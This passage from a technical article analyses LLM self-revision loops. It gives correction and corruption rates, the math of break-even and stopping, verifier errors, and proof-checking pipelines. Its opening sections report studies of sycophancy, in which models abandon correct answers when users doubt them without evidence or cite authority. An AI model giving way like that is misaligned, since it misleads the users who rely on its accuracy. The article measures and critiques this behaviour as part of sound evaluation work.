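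The comments on planted errors were accurate by design, so the experiment can't show whether Qwen3-8B would have followed mistaken comments as often.

### Giving way to "Are you sure?"

*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) tested the opposite failure with the FlipFlop experiment. A model answered a classification question, and a simulated user then challenged the answer without giving any evidence. Across ten models and seven tasks, the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points. The table shows the effect of each challenge.

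| Challenge | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 21.4% | 30.6% | −7.2 |
| "Are you sure?" | 24.8% | 36.4% | −8.1 |
| The user has a PhD and disagrees | 43.9% | 57.8% | −17.9 |
| The user's teacher called the answer wrong | 52.2% | 64.2% | −22.8 |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 54.4% | 68.9% | −22.9 |

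Models changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones, but accuracy still fell because most answers were right to begin with. GPT-4 started at 88.4% accuracy and changed 10.4% of its right answers, which lowered accuracy by about nine points. It also changed 30.3% of its wrong answers, which could raise it by at most three or four points. Overall, its measured accuracy fell by 6.4 points.

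All ten models are now obsolete, and newer ones seem less likely to change an answer when a user only asks "Are you sure?" *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this question changed 4% to 11% of answers, while a user's false claim changed 15% to 34%. *Sycophancy* is the usual name for giving way to a user at the expense of accuracy.

Repeated challenges can still sway newer models. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) repeated its tests in February 2026 on flagship models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Some withstood opening challenges that had succeeded against earlier models in October 2025, but they remained vulnerable to later challenges in the same conversation.

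These percentages are hard to compare across studies. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that each benchmark fixes the number of turns, the content of the challenge and whether the user names another answer. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), for example, the ranking of eleven frontier models under a bare challenge was almost unrelated to their ranking when the user stated an opposing opinion. A builder should therefore test models with the kind of objection that the loop will produce.

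The length of the reply matters too. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged four small open models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied how much they could write before giving a final answer. The table gives results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

| Model | Reply limit (tokens) | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
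|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 256 | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1,024 | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 |

With more room, the Qwen models corrected far more wrong answers, and the challenge became useful overall. OLMo's gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

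But the comparison starts from a weak first answer, a single letter given without written reasoning. The model could work through the question only after the user challenged it, so much of the gain may come from the reasoning rather than the user's doubt. A fairer test would also allow 1,024 tokens for the first answer. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of conversational question answering, found that empty challenges turned right answers wrong but didn't correct wrong ones. Extra reasoning may help less when the answer depends on recalling a fact.

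An apology is also a poor sign that the answer has changed. When OLMo wrote full-length replies, it opened 80% with a concession but changed only about a fifth of its right answers.

### Anchoring on the first draft

A reviser may accept that a draft is wrong and still produce something much like it. People do something similar, called anchoring, when a figure they have seen influences their estimate even after they learn it is wrong. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 reasoning models on problems with and without failed drafts in the context. The prompt included an instruction to verify each draft before writing a new solution. The table gives accuracy on 13 of the harder problems from AIME 2025, with 16 attempts at each.

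| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |

When given a bad draft, most open models lost 10 to 20 points on competition mathematics. The strongest models lost only a few points, and on some other problem sets they lost nothing. Correct drafts generally helped, so these figures don't measure the average effect of revising.

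Cheng and colleagues used the puzzle of making 24 from four numbers to see what the models were copying. Each solution can be drawn as a tree of operations, and the distance between two trees is the number of edits that turn one into the other. With the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8, a failed draft might be (8 − 4) × 7 − 8, which makes 20. Changing the last minus to a plus takes one edit but makes 36, and the solution (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4 requires a different arrangement. Models that had read a failed draft wrote solutions significantly closer to it than models that had not.

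Labelling the draft as incorrect and warning against copying it didn't remove the effect. When they had correctly judged the draft to be wrong, NVIDIA's Nemotron models recovered and sometimes did better than without a draft, but GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its normal accuracy. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy fell from round to round, whereas a majority vote over independent attempts kept improving.

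Anchoring may also explain some of the resistance that Jiang and colleagues found, because their solvers received every failed attempt along with the feedback. Rerunning the experiment with the feedback but without the failed attempts would test this.

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that avoids anchoring by generating independent solutions instead of revising one. It produced up to 29 solutions to each visual puzzle, using text, images and code, and a judge model compared them. The system scored 72.9%, while the best single model scored 54.2%. This gap doesn't measure the effect of skipping revision alone, since the system also used several models and far more attempts. Land had also tried iterative refinement and found that it reduced the variety of ideas and lowered performance. Variety matters on such puzzles because often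 only a few attempts reach the right solution.

Revision makes most sense when the draft's approach is sound and the fault is local, such as a missing unit conversion or an omitted name. If the approach is wrong, or repairs keep failing in the same way, it is better to start again with a prompt that includes any requirement the feedback revealed but leaves out the failed draft. Cheng and colleagues tried a milder version of this, in which the model first rewrote or filtered the bad draft, and it recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Starting again also discards whatever was good in the draft, which is a large loss when a long report has one wrong figure.

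### Why training against one failure can worsen the other

Jiang and colleagues suggest further training as the most promising way to make models more receptive to feedback, but the choice of training examples would matter a great deal. In their experiment, feedback always followed a wrong answer. A model trained only on such conversations could do well by changing its answer after every objection, and it would get no training in keeping a right answer.

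Suppose a critic makes 17 objections, of which 8 are sound and 9 are unsound. Before training, the reviser acts on half of the sound objections and a fifth of the unsound ones. If each sound change repairs a draft and each unsound change spoils one, the reviser repairs 4 drafts and spoils 1.8 on average. After training, it acts on 90% of the sound objections and 80% of the unsound ones, so it repairs 7.2 and spoils 7.2. Training has made the reviser much more receptive to feedback, but the loop's average net gain has fallen from 2.2 drafts to zero.

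Training can also teach a model to resist bad feedback. After Laban and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on synthetic conversations, it lost 60% less accuracy when challenged. But a model can become steadier by ignoring all feedback, including good feedback, so *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes between abandoning a right answer when the user offers no new information and correcting a wrong answer when the user supplies evidence.

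Lee found this trade-off when altering a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. One adjustment to Qwen3-4B cut the share of right answers the model abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but also cut the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. In this test, the model had to answer without reasoning. In a separate analysis, activation patterns that distinguished corrected from uncorrected wrong answers also helped predict which right answers the model would abandon when replies were short, but not when it replied in full. The trade-off may therefore be weaker when a model has room to examine an objection before responding, though the largest model tested had only 8 billion parameters.

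Training data should include valid objections to wrong drafts and invalid objections to correct drafts, worded similarly and with similar confidence. The model can then succeed only by checking whether the objection is true.

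## How accuracy changes over rounds, and when to stop

A round of revision corrects some wrong drafts and introduces errors into some correct ones. A developer who counts both after one round can tell whether it was worth running and estimate what more rounds would do.

### The break-even point

Let *p*₀ be the share of drafts that are right before a round, and *p*₁ the share that are right after it. The correction rate *c* is the share of wrong drafts that the round makes right. The corruption rate γ is the share of right drafts that it makes wrong. After the round, the right answers consist of right drafts that survived and wrong drafts that the round repaired:

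*p*₁ = *p*₀(1 − γ) + (1 − *p*₀)*c*.

Subtracting *p*₀ from both sides gives the change in accuracy:

*p*₁ − *p*₀ = (1 − *p*₀)*c* − *p*₀γ.

This is simple accounting, so it holds exactly for any set of tasks on which someone has counted the repaired and spoiled drafts. Accuracy stays the same when the two terms on the right are equal, which happens when

*c*/γ = *p*₀/(1 − *p*₀).

At 75% accuracy there are three right drafts for every wrong one, so *c*, the share of wrong drafts repaired, has to be three times γ, the share of right drafts spoiled, to keep accuracy from falling. At 95% it has to be 19 times γ. Because *c* can't exceed 100%, a loop that starts at 95% must lose accuracy if it spoils more than 1 in 19 right drafts (about 5.3%), even if it repairs every wrong one.

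Spoiling right drafts does much less harm when starting accuracy is low. Welleck and colleagues' trained corrector spoiled about a third of the right drafts and repaired only about 17% of the wrong ones, but accuracy still more than doubled because so few drafts were right to begin with.

In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) measured both rates by having one model solve 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again with another model's solutions in the context. Given Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When the models swapped roles, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of its 173 right ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. The rates therefore depend on the particular combination of model, prompt, context and tasks, so a builder can't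 look them up for a model alone.

Accuracy before and after a round isn't enough to work out the correction rate (the share of wrong answers corrected) or the corruption rate (the share of right answers spoiled). When Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 review 200 answers, the number of right ones fell from 191 to 183. Reitich points out that GPT-4 could have spoiled eight answers and corrected none, or spoiled 17 and corrected all nine wrong ones. The corruption rate was therefore between 4.2% and 8.9%, but the correction rate could have been anything from 0 to 100%.

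### Many rounds at constant rates

If *c* and γ stay the same from round to round, the accuracy after round *t* + 1 follows from the accuracy after round *t*:

*p*ₜ₊₁ = *c* + (1 − *c* − γ)*p*ₜ.

Accuracy stops changing when *p*ₜ₊₁ = *p*ₜ. Solving for that value gives the limit

*L* = *c*/(*c* + γ).

Subtracting *L* from both sides of the recurrence shows that each round multiplies the distance from the limit by 1 − *c* − γ, so

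*p*ₜ = *L* + (1 − *c* − γ)ᵗ(*p*₀ − *L*).

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same formula with different names for the quantities. Their "confidence level" CL is 1 − γ, their "critique score" CS is *c*, and their α is CL − CS, or 1 − *c* − γ. They call the limit an upper bound, although accuracy that starts above it falls towards it.

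Suppose each round of a loop corrects 30% of wrong drafts and spoils 5% of right ones. Accuracy then approaches a limit of 0.30/0.35, or 85.7%, and each round closes 35% of the remaining gap to that limit. The table shows the accuracy of two models with these rates.

| Rounds | Model starting at 75% | Model starting at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.00% | 95.00% |
| 1 | 78.75% | 91.75% |
| 2 | 81.2% | 89.6% |
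| 3 | 82.8% | 88.3% |
| 5 | 84.5% | 86.8% |
| 10 | 85.6% | 85.8% |

After ten rounds, it hardly matters which model had the better first drafts. Once accuracy reaches its limit, the loop still changes answers. In each round, it corrects about 43 out of 1,000 drafts and spoils about 43 others.

Under constant rates, accuracy normally moves in only one direction. (The exception is a loop with *c* + γ above 100%, which changes so many answers that accuracy alternates between above and below its limit.) A second round will lower accuracy further if the first lowered it, but if the first round helps, each later one helps less. In the example, the weaker model gains 3.75 points, then 2.44, 1.58 and 1.03. The first decision is therefore whether to start, and after that only whether the next gain justifies another round. A peak after two or three rounds, followed by a decline, can occur only if the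 rates change.

### How well the formula fits

Yang and colleagues tested the formula on eight models, from open ones with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4 Turbo, using eight sets of tasks that covered mathematics, programming, following instructions and general knowledge. They measured the starting accuracy and the two rates from a single round, calculated the rest of the curve, and compared it with the results of five real rounds. In each round, they only asked the question again with the latest answer in the context.

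The calculated curves lie close to the measured ones, and accuracy approached the limit without passing it. Yang and colleagues plot the fit but don't give an average error, so its closeness is hard to quantify. In a further test, they replaced Llama 3 8B's first answers to set its starting accuracy at 0%, 20% and so on up to 100%. Its accuracy ended at the same level each time, as the formula predicts.

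The experiment suited the theory in that each model received only its latest answer, so its chance of changing that answer couldn't depend on earlier rounds. In a loop that keeps every draft and comment in the context, as Self-Refine does, that chance could depend on earlier rounds. The experiment used no tools or outside feedback, and its models are now old.

The formula also explains why an answer key makes a loop look so good. If the key protects every right draft, γ is 0 and accuracy becomes

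*p*ₜ = 1 − (1 − *c*)ᵗ(1 − *p*₀),

which approaches 100% however poor the reviser is. In practice it would stop short of that, because some questions are beyond the model and no number of rounds will repair them.

### Why the rates change

Those unrepairable questions also make the correction rate fall over time. If 50 of 100 wrong drafts have a 60% chance of repair in each round and the other 50 have no chance, the first round repairs 30, so *c* is 30%. That leaves 20 repairable drafts among 70, and the second round repairs 12 of them, or 17% of the 70. In the third round the rate is about 8%. A builder who measured 30% in the first round and assumed it was constant would greatly overestimate the repairs in later rounds.

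*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* gave GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to ten attempts each to repair failed programs. The first repair attempt produced 53% of the total improvement in the share of tests passed. A failed program was 36 times as likely to be repaired if another first draft for the same task had passed. In about 38% of the cases that were never repaired, the model returned the same wrong program on all ten attempts. This rose to about 49% when the context included all earlier drafts.

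*Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) found that models repairing code without outside feedback fixed most of the recoverable problems in the first two passes. After that, they kept returning to the same places and making similar edits. GPT-5.3 Codex fixed the most problems in two passes, while Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 had the most problems left after five. More reasoning didn't help, but most models used up the token limit on reasoning before writing any code, so a higher limit might have changed the result. Zhang and Kothari found that when models received test results as feedback, reasoning models kept improving over the rounds while the others levelled off early.

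Text can settle in a similar way. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, GPT-5.5 revised 50 abstracts ten times each. At a temperature of 0, the first round changed about 6% of the text and the last about 0.03%. Every abstract reached a version that GPT-5.5 returned unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average. At the default temperature, 94% of the abstracts reached such a version, after 4.7 rounds on average, though the model sometimes made small changes again later.

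The researchers suggest stopping when two rounds in a row each change less than 2% of the text and less than 3% of the word count. At the default temperature, the abstracts entered this stable stretch after about 2.4 rounds on average. A judge model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, preferred the final version of all ten abstracts it compared and found no change in meaning. But the prompt asked GPT-5.5 to improve the style and preserve every claim, and no human expert checked the results. The rule is still a sensible way to avoid paying for rounds that change very little.

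Drafts can stop changing before accuracy reaches its limit. At the limit, repairs and damage cancel out. If the model returns every draft unchanged, the repair and damage rates are both zero, and accuracy stays where it is. A loop whose formula predicts 85.7% may therefore stay at 80% because the model has stopped editing.

Reitich tested three other ways in which measured rates can fail to carry over.

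**The mix of tasks.** Reitich measured the rates on arithmetic problems of five levels of complexity and used them to predict Mistral's accuracy on new problems. When the new problems had the same mix of levels, predictions from a single pair of rates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average. When the new problems were all of one level, those predictions were off by 7.1 points, and predictions from separate rates for each level were off by 3.8. The error can also carry through a chain of steps. When Reitich added a second step that checked and fixed the answers, a single set of rates gave a final accuracy for one group of problems that was off by 12 points, while the group's own rates gave one that was off by less than two.

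Llama 3.2 wrote four answers to each of 200 mathematics problems, and Qwen 2.5 picked one. The first answer served as the draft, so choosing a different one counted as a revision. Qwen chose the draft 79% of the time when it was listed first, but only 28% of the time after Reitich shuffled the list. Shuffling the same answers raised the correction rate from 25.5% to 34.9% and the corruption rate from 1.7% to 8.4%. Qwen's apparent skill at preserving right drafts was therefore partly a preference for the first answer listed.

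Llama 3.2 revised 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when it received only the task and its own program, and 100 when it also received material written by Mistral. Because all the programs were already correct, the test didn't measure whether the extra material would help fix wrong ones. But adding context meant to help can more than triple the number of correct programs that revision breaks, so a builder should measure the rates again after any such change.

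### Which recent models gain

Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, applied the same break-even condition to newer models on two sets of mathematics problems and one of questions that require several steps of reasoning. With no outside feedback, o3-mini gained 3.4 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini stayed level. GPT-5 and four other models lost accuracy. (These add up to eight models, although Liu and Meng's summary counts seven.)

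The models that didn't lose accuracy all had corruption rates below about 0.5%. That boundary was observed for these models and tasks, and the formula doesn't imply it. With a corruption rate of 0.5%, a model at 95% accuracy needs a correction rate of 9.5% to break even, while a model at 75% needs only 1.5%. A weaker model can gain accuracy even with a much higher corruption rate. In Reitich's experiment, Mistral gained about 50 points despite corrupting 5.8% of its right answers, though it was given another model's solutions to read. The 0.5% figure is more useful as a warning that even a low corruption rate can reduce an accurate model's accuracy.

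Liu and Meng also changed the prompt so that the model had to verify its answer before revising it. GPT-4o mini's corruption rate fell from 2% to 0%, and its accuracy rose by 0.2 points instead of falling by 6.2. A corruption rate of 2% can lower accuracy by at most two points per round, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds. The new prompt made almost no difference to models that were already below the 0.5% boundary.

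The result fits the formula well. Lowering γ to zero stops the damage, but a gain also requires a correction rate *c* above zero, and the new prompt seems to have raised *c* little. Liu and Meng suspect that raising it takes further training. They also tried stopping the loop adaptively, which prevented harmful revisions but lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. They attribute the drop to asking the model to state its confidence.

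*Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) uses a related prompt that needs no first draft. The prompt gives the model the problem and an answer, which may be random, and tells it to check the answer before solving the problem. The paper argues that checking an answer is easier than producing one, that checking leads the model to reason backwards from the answer, and that criticising someone else's answer encourages more critical thinking.

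### Do stronger models leave harder errors?

GPT-5 lost accuracy although it is a far better model than GPT-3.5. One proposed explanation is that a strong model avoids easy mistakes, so the few it makes are hard to repair. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, calls this the error depth hypothesis. Three models attempted 500 of the more complex problems from a grade-school mathematics set, and each then had to verify and correct the answers it got wrong.

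| Model | First answers right | Wrong answers corrected | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 94.0% | 5 of 30 (16.7%) | 6–35% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 45 of 168 (26.8%) | 20–34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 43 of 148 (29.1%) | 22–37% |

DeepSeek had the lowest correction rate, but with only 30 errors its interval includes the rates of both other models. After up to three rounds, DeepSeek had corrected 20% of its errors, Claude 61% and GPT-3.5 68%, a much larger difference that chance can't easily explain. But Li gave the models only wrong answers to revise, so a model that often changes its answers would do well on this test, and it might change just as many right answers to wrong ones.

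The evidence about the kinds of error is weaker still. Li reports that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation mistakes, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's, and that most of DeepSeek's errors came from misreading the problem or faulty logic. But the models classified their own errors, and nobody checked the labels. DeepSeek's shares of 44%, 33% and 22% also can't be calculated from all 30 of its errors, though a sample of nine would give those figures.

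Other studies support one half of the hypothesis, that some errors are harder to repair than others. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), seven models repaired about 77% of name errors, where a program refers to something that doesn't exist, but only about 45% of assertion errors, where it runs and gives a wrong result. That doesn't show that stronger models have lower correction rates, and with good feedback a strong model can also be the best at repairs. In *CCTU* (2026), a test of tool use that gave models detailed feedback on their errors, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest correction rate at 65.4%, while the older o3 corrected only 18.6%.

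The difference in the models' accuracy explains much of the pattern. DeepSeek starts at 94% accuracy and corrects 16.7% of its wrong answers, so a loop lowers its accuracy if it changes more than about 1.1% of right answers to wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, given its own accuracy and correction rate, the threshold is 13.6%. Even if both models' errors were equally hard to repair, revision would be far riskier for the more accurate one. A proper test of the hypothesis would give several models the same wrong answers to correct, mixed with right ones.

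### Adding a verifier that makes mistakes

So far, every draft has gone through every round. Most loops have a verifier that decides which drafts need revision, and it makes mistakes of its own. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, add two more rates to the model. Let *a* be the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong drafts that the verifier passes, and *r* the false rejection rate, the share of right drafts that it fails. If a share *p* of the drafts is right, the share that the verifier accepts is

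*A* = (1 − *r*)*p* + *a*(1 − *p*) = *a* + *Jp*,

where *J* = 1 − *a* − *r*. *J* measures how well the verifier separates right drafts from wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts both equally often.

If *J* is above 0 and the verifier's error rates stay fixed, this acceptance rate can rise only when accuracy does. If the error rates drift, the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 10% of correct drafts and at first wrongly accepts 20% of incorrect ones. When 80% of drafts are correct, it accepts 76% of all drafts. Now suppose revision lowers accuracy to 70% but makes the incorrect drafts more persuasive, so the verifier accepts half of them. It then accepts 78% of all drafts. A judge that becomes more lenient toward its own text over the rounds could cause this drift.

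In a loop that stops as soon as the verifier accepts a draft, the same thing can happen without any drift. If 800 of 1,000 drafts are right, the same verifier with its original error rates accepts 760 and sends 240 for revision, including 80 that were right. If the reviser spoils 60% of right drafts and repairs 10% of wrong ones, 48 of the 240 are right after revision. The verifier then accepts about 82 of the 240, which raises the total accepted from 760 to 842. But the number of right drafts among the original 1,000 has fallen from 800 to 768.

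Correct drafts that the verifier has already rejected once are especially at risk, because the verifier may well reject them again. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models checking their own answers became steadily worse at recognising the correct answers still in the loop. Some of that decline is probably a selection effect, since the correct answers that are easy to recognise leave the loop first. In that study, the loop still corrected more wrong answers than it made correct answers wrong.

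### A rule for stopping

The break-even condition also works for a single draft. Let *b* be the probability that the draft is right, given the verifier's verdicts so far. One more round changes that probability by (1 − *b*)*c* − *b*γ on average, so another round is worthwhile only if

*b* < *c*/(*c* + γ).

The threshold is the same number as the limit in the formula for many rounds. The verifier's error rates don't affect it, but they do affect the estimate of *b*. Wu and colleagues ask the verifier about each draft *M* times and count the approvals, *S*. If the probability that the draft was right before these checks was *q*, Bayes' rule gives

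*b* = *q*(1 − *r*)ˢ*r*ᴹ⁻ˢ / [*q*(1 − *r*)ˢ*r*ᴹ⁻ˢ + (1 − *q*)*a*ˢ(1 − *a*)ᴹ⁻ˢ].

Suppose *q* is 75%, the verifier wrongly accepts 30% of wrong drafts and wrongly rejects 20% of right ones, and it checks the draft eight times. Then *b* is about 10% if three of the eight checks approve the draft, 50% if four do, and 90% if five do. With *c* = 0.30 and γ = 0.05, the threshold is 85.7%, so the loop should revise the draft if it gets four approvals and stop if it gets five.

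The threshold depends on the reviser, and ranged from 28.9% to 95.4% in Wu and colleagues' experiments. At 95.4%, the loop should revise the draft even after five approvals. At 28.9%, it should return the draft after four approvals, even though the verifier rejected it half the time, because revision would probably do more harm than good. No fixed number of rounds or approvals suits both cases.

The calculation treats the eight checks as independent. A model that misreads a draft once is likely to misread it again, so eight approvals may be much weaker evidence than the formula implies.

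Wu and colleagues tested the rule with small open models. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers on grade-school mathematics problems in four settings. "Fallback" is a more cautious rule that doesn't use the estimated rates.

| Setting | *J* | No revision | Five rounds | Stopping rule | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, favourable | 0.39 | 74.0 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
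| Qwen2.5-3B, stress | 0.46 | 70.0 | 11.6 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Mistral 7B, stress | 0.18 | 50.7 | 4.7 | 46.3 | 48.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, stress | 0.03 | 80.3 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 79.3 |

In the Qwen stress test, Wu and colleagues' stopping rule gained 2.2 points over no revision, which could be due to chance. The 60.6-point gain they emphasise is over a loop forced through five harmful rounds with a mismatched prompt. The rule helped mainly by preventing most revision, running only 0.72 rounds on average. In the favourable setting, it stopped too soon and missed out on three points.

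With Llama, the rule failed badly. The verifier accepted right and wrong drafts almost equally often, so its votes carried almost no information and the estimates of its error rates were far off. The fallback, which is meant for such cases, starts with the first draft as the current best and replaces it only if a later draft gets at least five more approvals out of eight. Wu and colleagues calculate that even with Llama's verifier, the fallback would replace a right draft with a wrong one only about 0.6% of the time in each round. However, it also rejects many real improvements.

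They recommend checking a labelled sample to choose between the rules. If the verifier accepts right and wrong drafts at nearly the same rate, the builder should use the fallback. Given the figures for Mistral and Llama, leaving the first draft alone would have been slightly better than the fallback.

In another of their experiments, accuracy did peak in the middle, rising from 45% to 87% after two rounds and then falling to 12% by the sixth. The researchers had introduced the mismatched prompt in the third round, so the result shows what happens when the rates change suddenly. It isn't evidence that ordinary loops peak after two rounds.

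### Measuring the rates before choosing the number of rounds

A builder can measure *c* and γ on a few hundred tasks if there is some way to tell right answers from wrong ones. The tasks should resemble those the loop will handle in use.

1. Write the first drafts with the best available prompt, and mark each one right or wrong.
2. Run one round on every draft, including the right ones, with exactly the prompts, context and tools of the finished loop. Mark the results by the same standard.
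3. Count the drafts that went from wrong to right, from right to wrong, and stayed the same.
4. Calculate *c* and γ, and compare *c*/γ with *p*₀/(1 − *p*₀).
5. If the round helped, run two more on the same tasks and count again.

Suppose a model gets 300 of 400 tasks right. A round of refinement repairs 30 of the 100 wrong drafts and spoils 15 of the 300 right ones, so *c* is 30%, γ is 5% and accuracy rises by 3.75 points. If the round tended neither to help nor to harm, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. At the same rates, a model that gets 380 right would have 6 drafts repaired and 19 spoiled, so the builder should not refine its drafts.

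For an accurate model, the main difficulty is finding enough wrong drafts. At 95% accuracy, it takes 2,000 first drafts to find 100 wrong ones. The builder can save calls by revising all the wrong drafts but only a random few hundred of the right ones, since *c* and γ are separate rates. Measuring very low corruption rates takes larger samples. If a round spoils none of 300 right drafts, the true rate could still be about 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.5% takes about 600 right drafts with none spoiled.

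Formatting can distort both counts. A grading program may fail to read a correct answer in the wrong format. If revision fixes only the format, the round appears to have corrected an error. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) found that changes in format accounted for nearly all the large gains and losses in its tests of small and medium-sized models. Depending on the prompt, the unreadable answers appeared mostly before revision, which made revision look helpful, or mostly after it, which made revision look harmful. The builder should count unreadable answers separately or force every answer into a fixed format.

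Calculating the rates separately for groups of tasks that might differ, such as short and long problems, can also help. In Reitich's arithmetic experiment, rates from two samples predicted that, in a third sample, Mistral's solutions would make Llama worse at every level of complexity. Leaving those solutions out avoided a loss of 20 points. On ordinary mathematics problems, none of the six question features Reitich tried, such as length, clearly separated the good cases from the bad ones. Small groups also produce unreliable rates, so a builder who tries many ways of splitting the sample should confirm the best one on new tasks.

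The second and third rounds show whether the rates are constant. In the example, the formula predicts gains of 2.4 and 1.6 points. If the real gains are much smaller, this reviser probably can't fix the drafts that are still wrong, and a fresh attempt or better feedback is likely to help more than another round. If the gains match, the builder can continue until the next gain is worth less than the model calls it requires.

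When a verifier chooses which drafts to revise, the builder should take the counts from the drafts it rejects, since the reviser will change only those. The builder should also record how often the verifier accepts correct drafts and how often it accepts incorrect ones, and check in later rounds whether those rates have changed. All these measurements should be repeated whenever the model, prompt or feedback changes.

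## Loops that write and check mathematical proofs

Loops that write and check proofs are the strongest case for letting a model check its own work. In 2023, models that reviewed their own answers to grade-school math problems usually made them worse. By 2025, loops built on the same idea were solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, and by 2026 they were producing proofs good enough for specialist journals.

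A critic can check more in a proof than in a short answer. Every step must follow from earlier steps or known results, so the critic can look for one that doesn't, even without knowing the solution.

### Six steps to an olympiad proof

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a loop from ordinary prompts and ran it separately with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. In each run, one model does all the work:

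1. It writes a solution. The prompt demands a justification for every step and asks for partial results if the model can't find a complete proof.
2. It reviews and improves its draft.
3. Under a verifier prompt, it checks the solution step by step and writes an error report.
4. It reviews the report and deletes mistaken objections. This step is optional.
5. It revises the solution in response to the report, and the loop returns to step 3.
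6. The program accepts a solution that passes five checks, and gives up if serious faults keep appearing.

Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call, and it nearly always used them all on the first draft. Step 2 is a second call with another 32,768 tokens, so some of the improvement comes from the extra reasoning.

The verifier prompt tells the model not to repair anything and to classify each fault as a critical error or a justification gap. A critical error breaks the argument, such as concluding from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D. (With 5 > 4 and 3 > 0, this would give 2 > 4.) The verifier skips whatever depends on the error but still checks independent parts of the proof. A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks a full argument. The verifier assumes the step is true and continues, so a single report can cover the whole proof.

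Steps 4 and 5 protect sound work from bad feedback. If the model disagrees with an objection, the prompt encourages it to reword the passage to prevent further misunderstanding.

The five checks reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections. Suppose one check passes a flawed proof 30% of the time and a sound proof 90% of the time. If the checks were independent, a flawed proof would pass all five about 0.2% of the time, and a sound one about 59%. The loop can be this strict because a sound proof that fails gets another round. But all five checks use the same model and prompt, so they aren't independent. Huang and Yang report that the verifier seldom missed critical errors, but they base this on long use and did not measure it.

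The loop solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO with each of the three models. The evaluation project MathArena instead had each model write 32 solutions per problem and choose one for human graders. Gemini scored 31.6%, Grok 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. The whole procedure works much better than choosing from 32 drafts, but the comparison doesn't show why, because the prompts differed and Huang and Yang ran their loop several times without matching the amount of computation MathArena used.

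MathArena also ran the loop with Gemini on a 2025 contest for university students, held after Huang and Yang released their code. The loop scored 94.5%, against 57.7% for Gemini alone. The prompts therefore weren't just tuned to six olympiad problems, though the loop again used more computation.

### Long chains and weak checks

Small open models often check proofs poorly and follow instructions unreliably, so they do badly in a loop that depends on the verifier's verdict. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a loop that continues regardless of the verdict. The model solves a problem, then repeatedly writes a verification report and revises the solution. Many such chains run in parallel, and a vote over their answers decides the result.

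They apply the recurrence for accuracy over rounds to a single problem, so *c* is now the chance that one round repairs a wrong solution, and γ is the chance that it spoils a correct one. After many rounds, a chain is right with probability *c*/(*c* + γ). If *c* is greater than γ, this is more than half, so a vote over enough independent chains will almost certainly be right, even if individual checks are weak.

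Even that condition can be stricter than necessary. Suppose *c* is 2% and γ is 4%, so that each chain ends up right a third of the time. The right answer still wins the vote if no single wrong answer is reached by a third of the chains. But the chains have to be long, because each round closes only 6% of the remaining distance to that one-third limit, and getting halfway there takes about 11 rounds.

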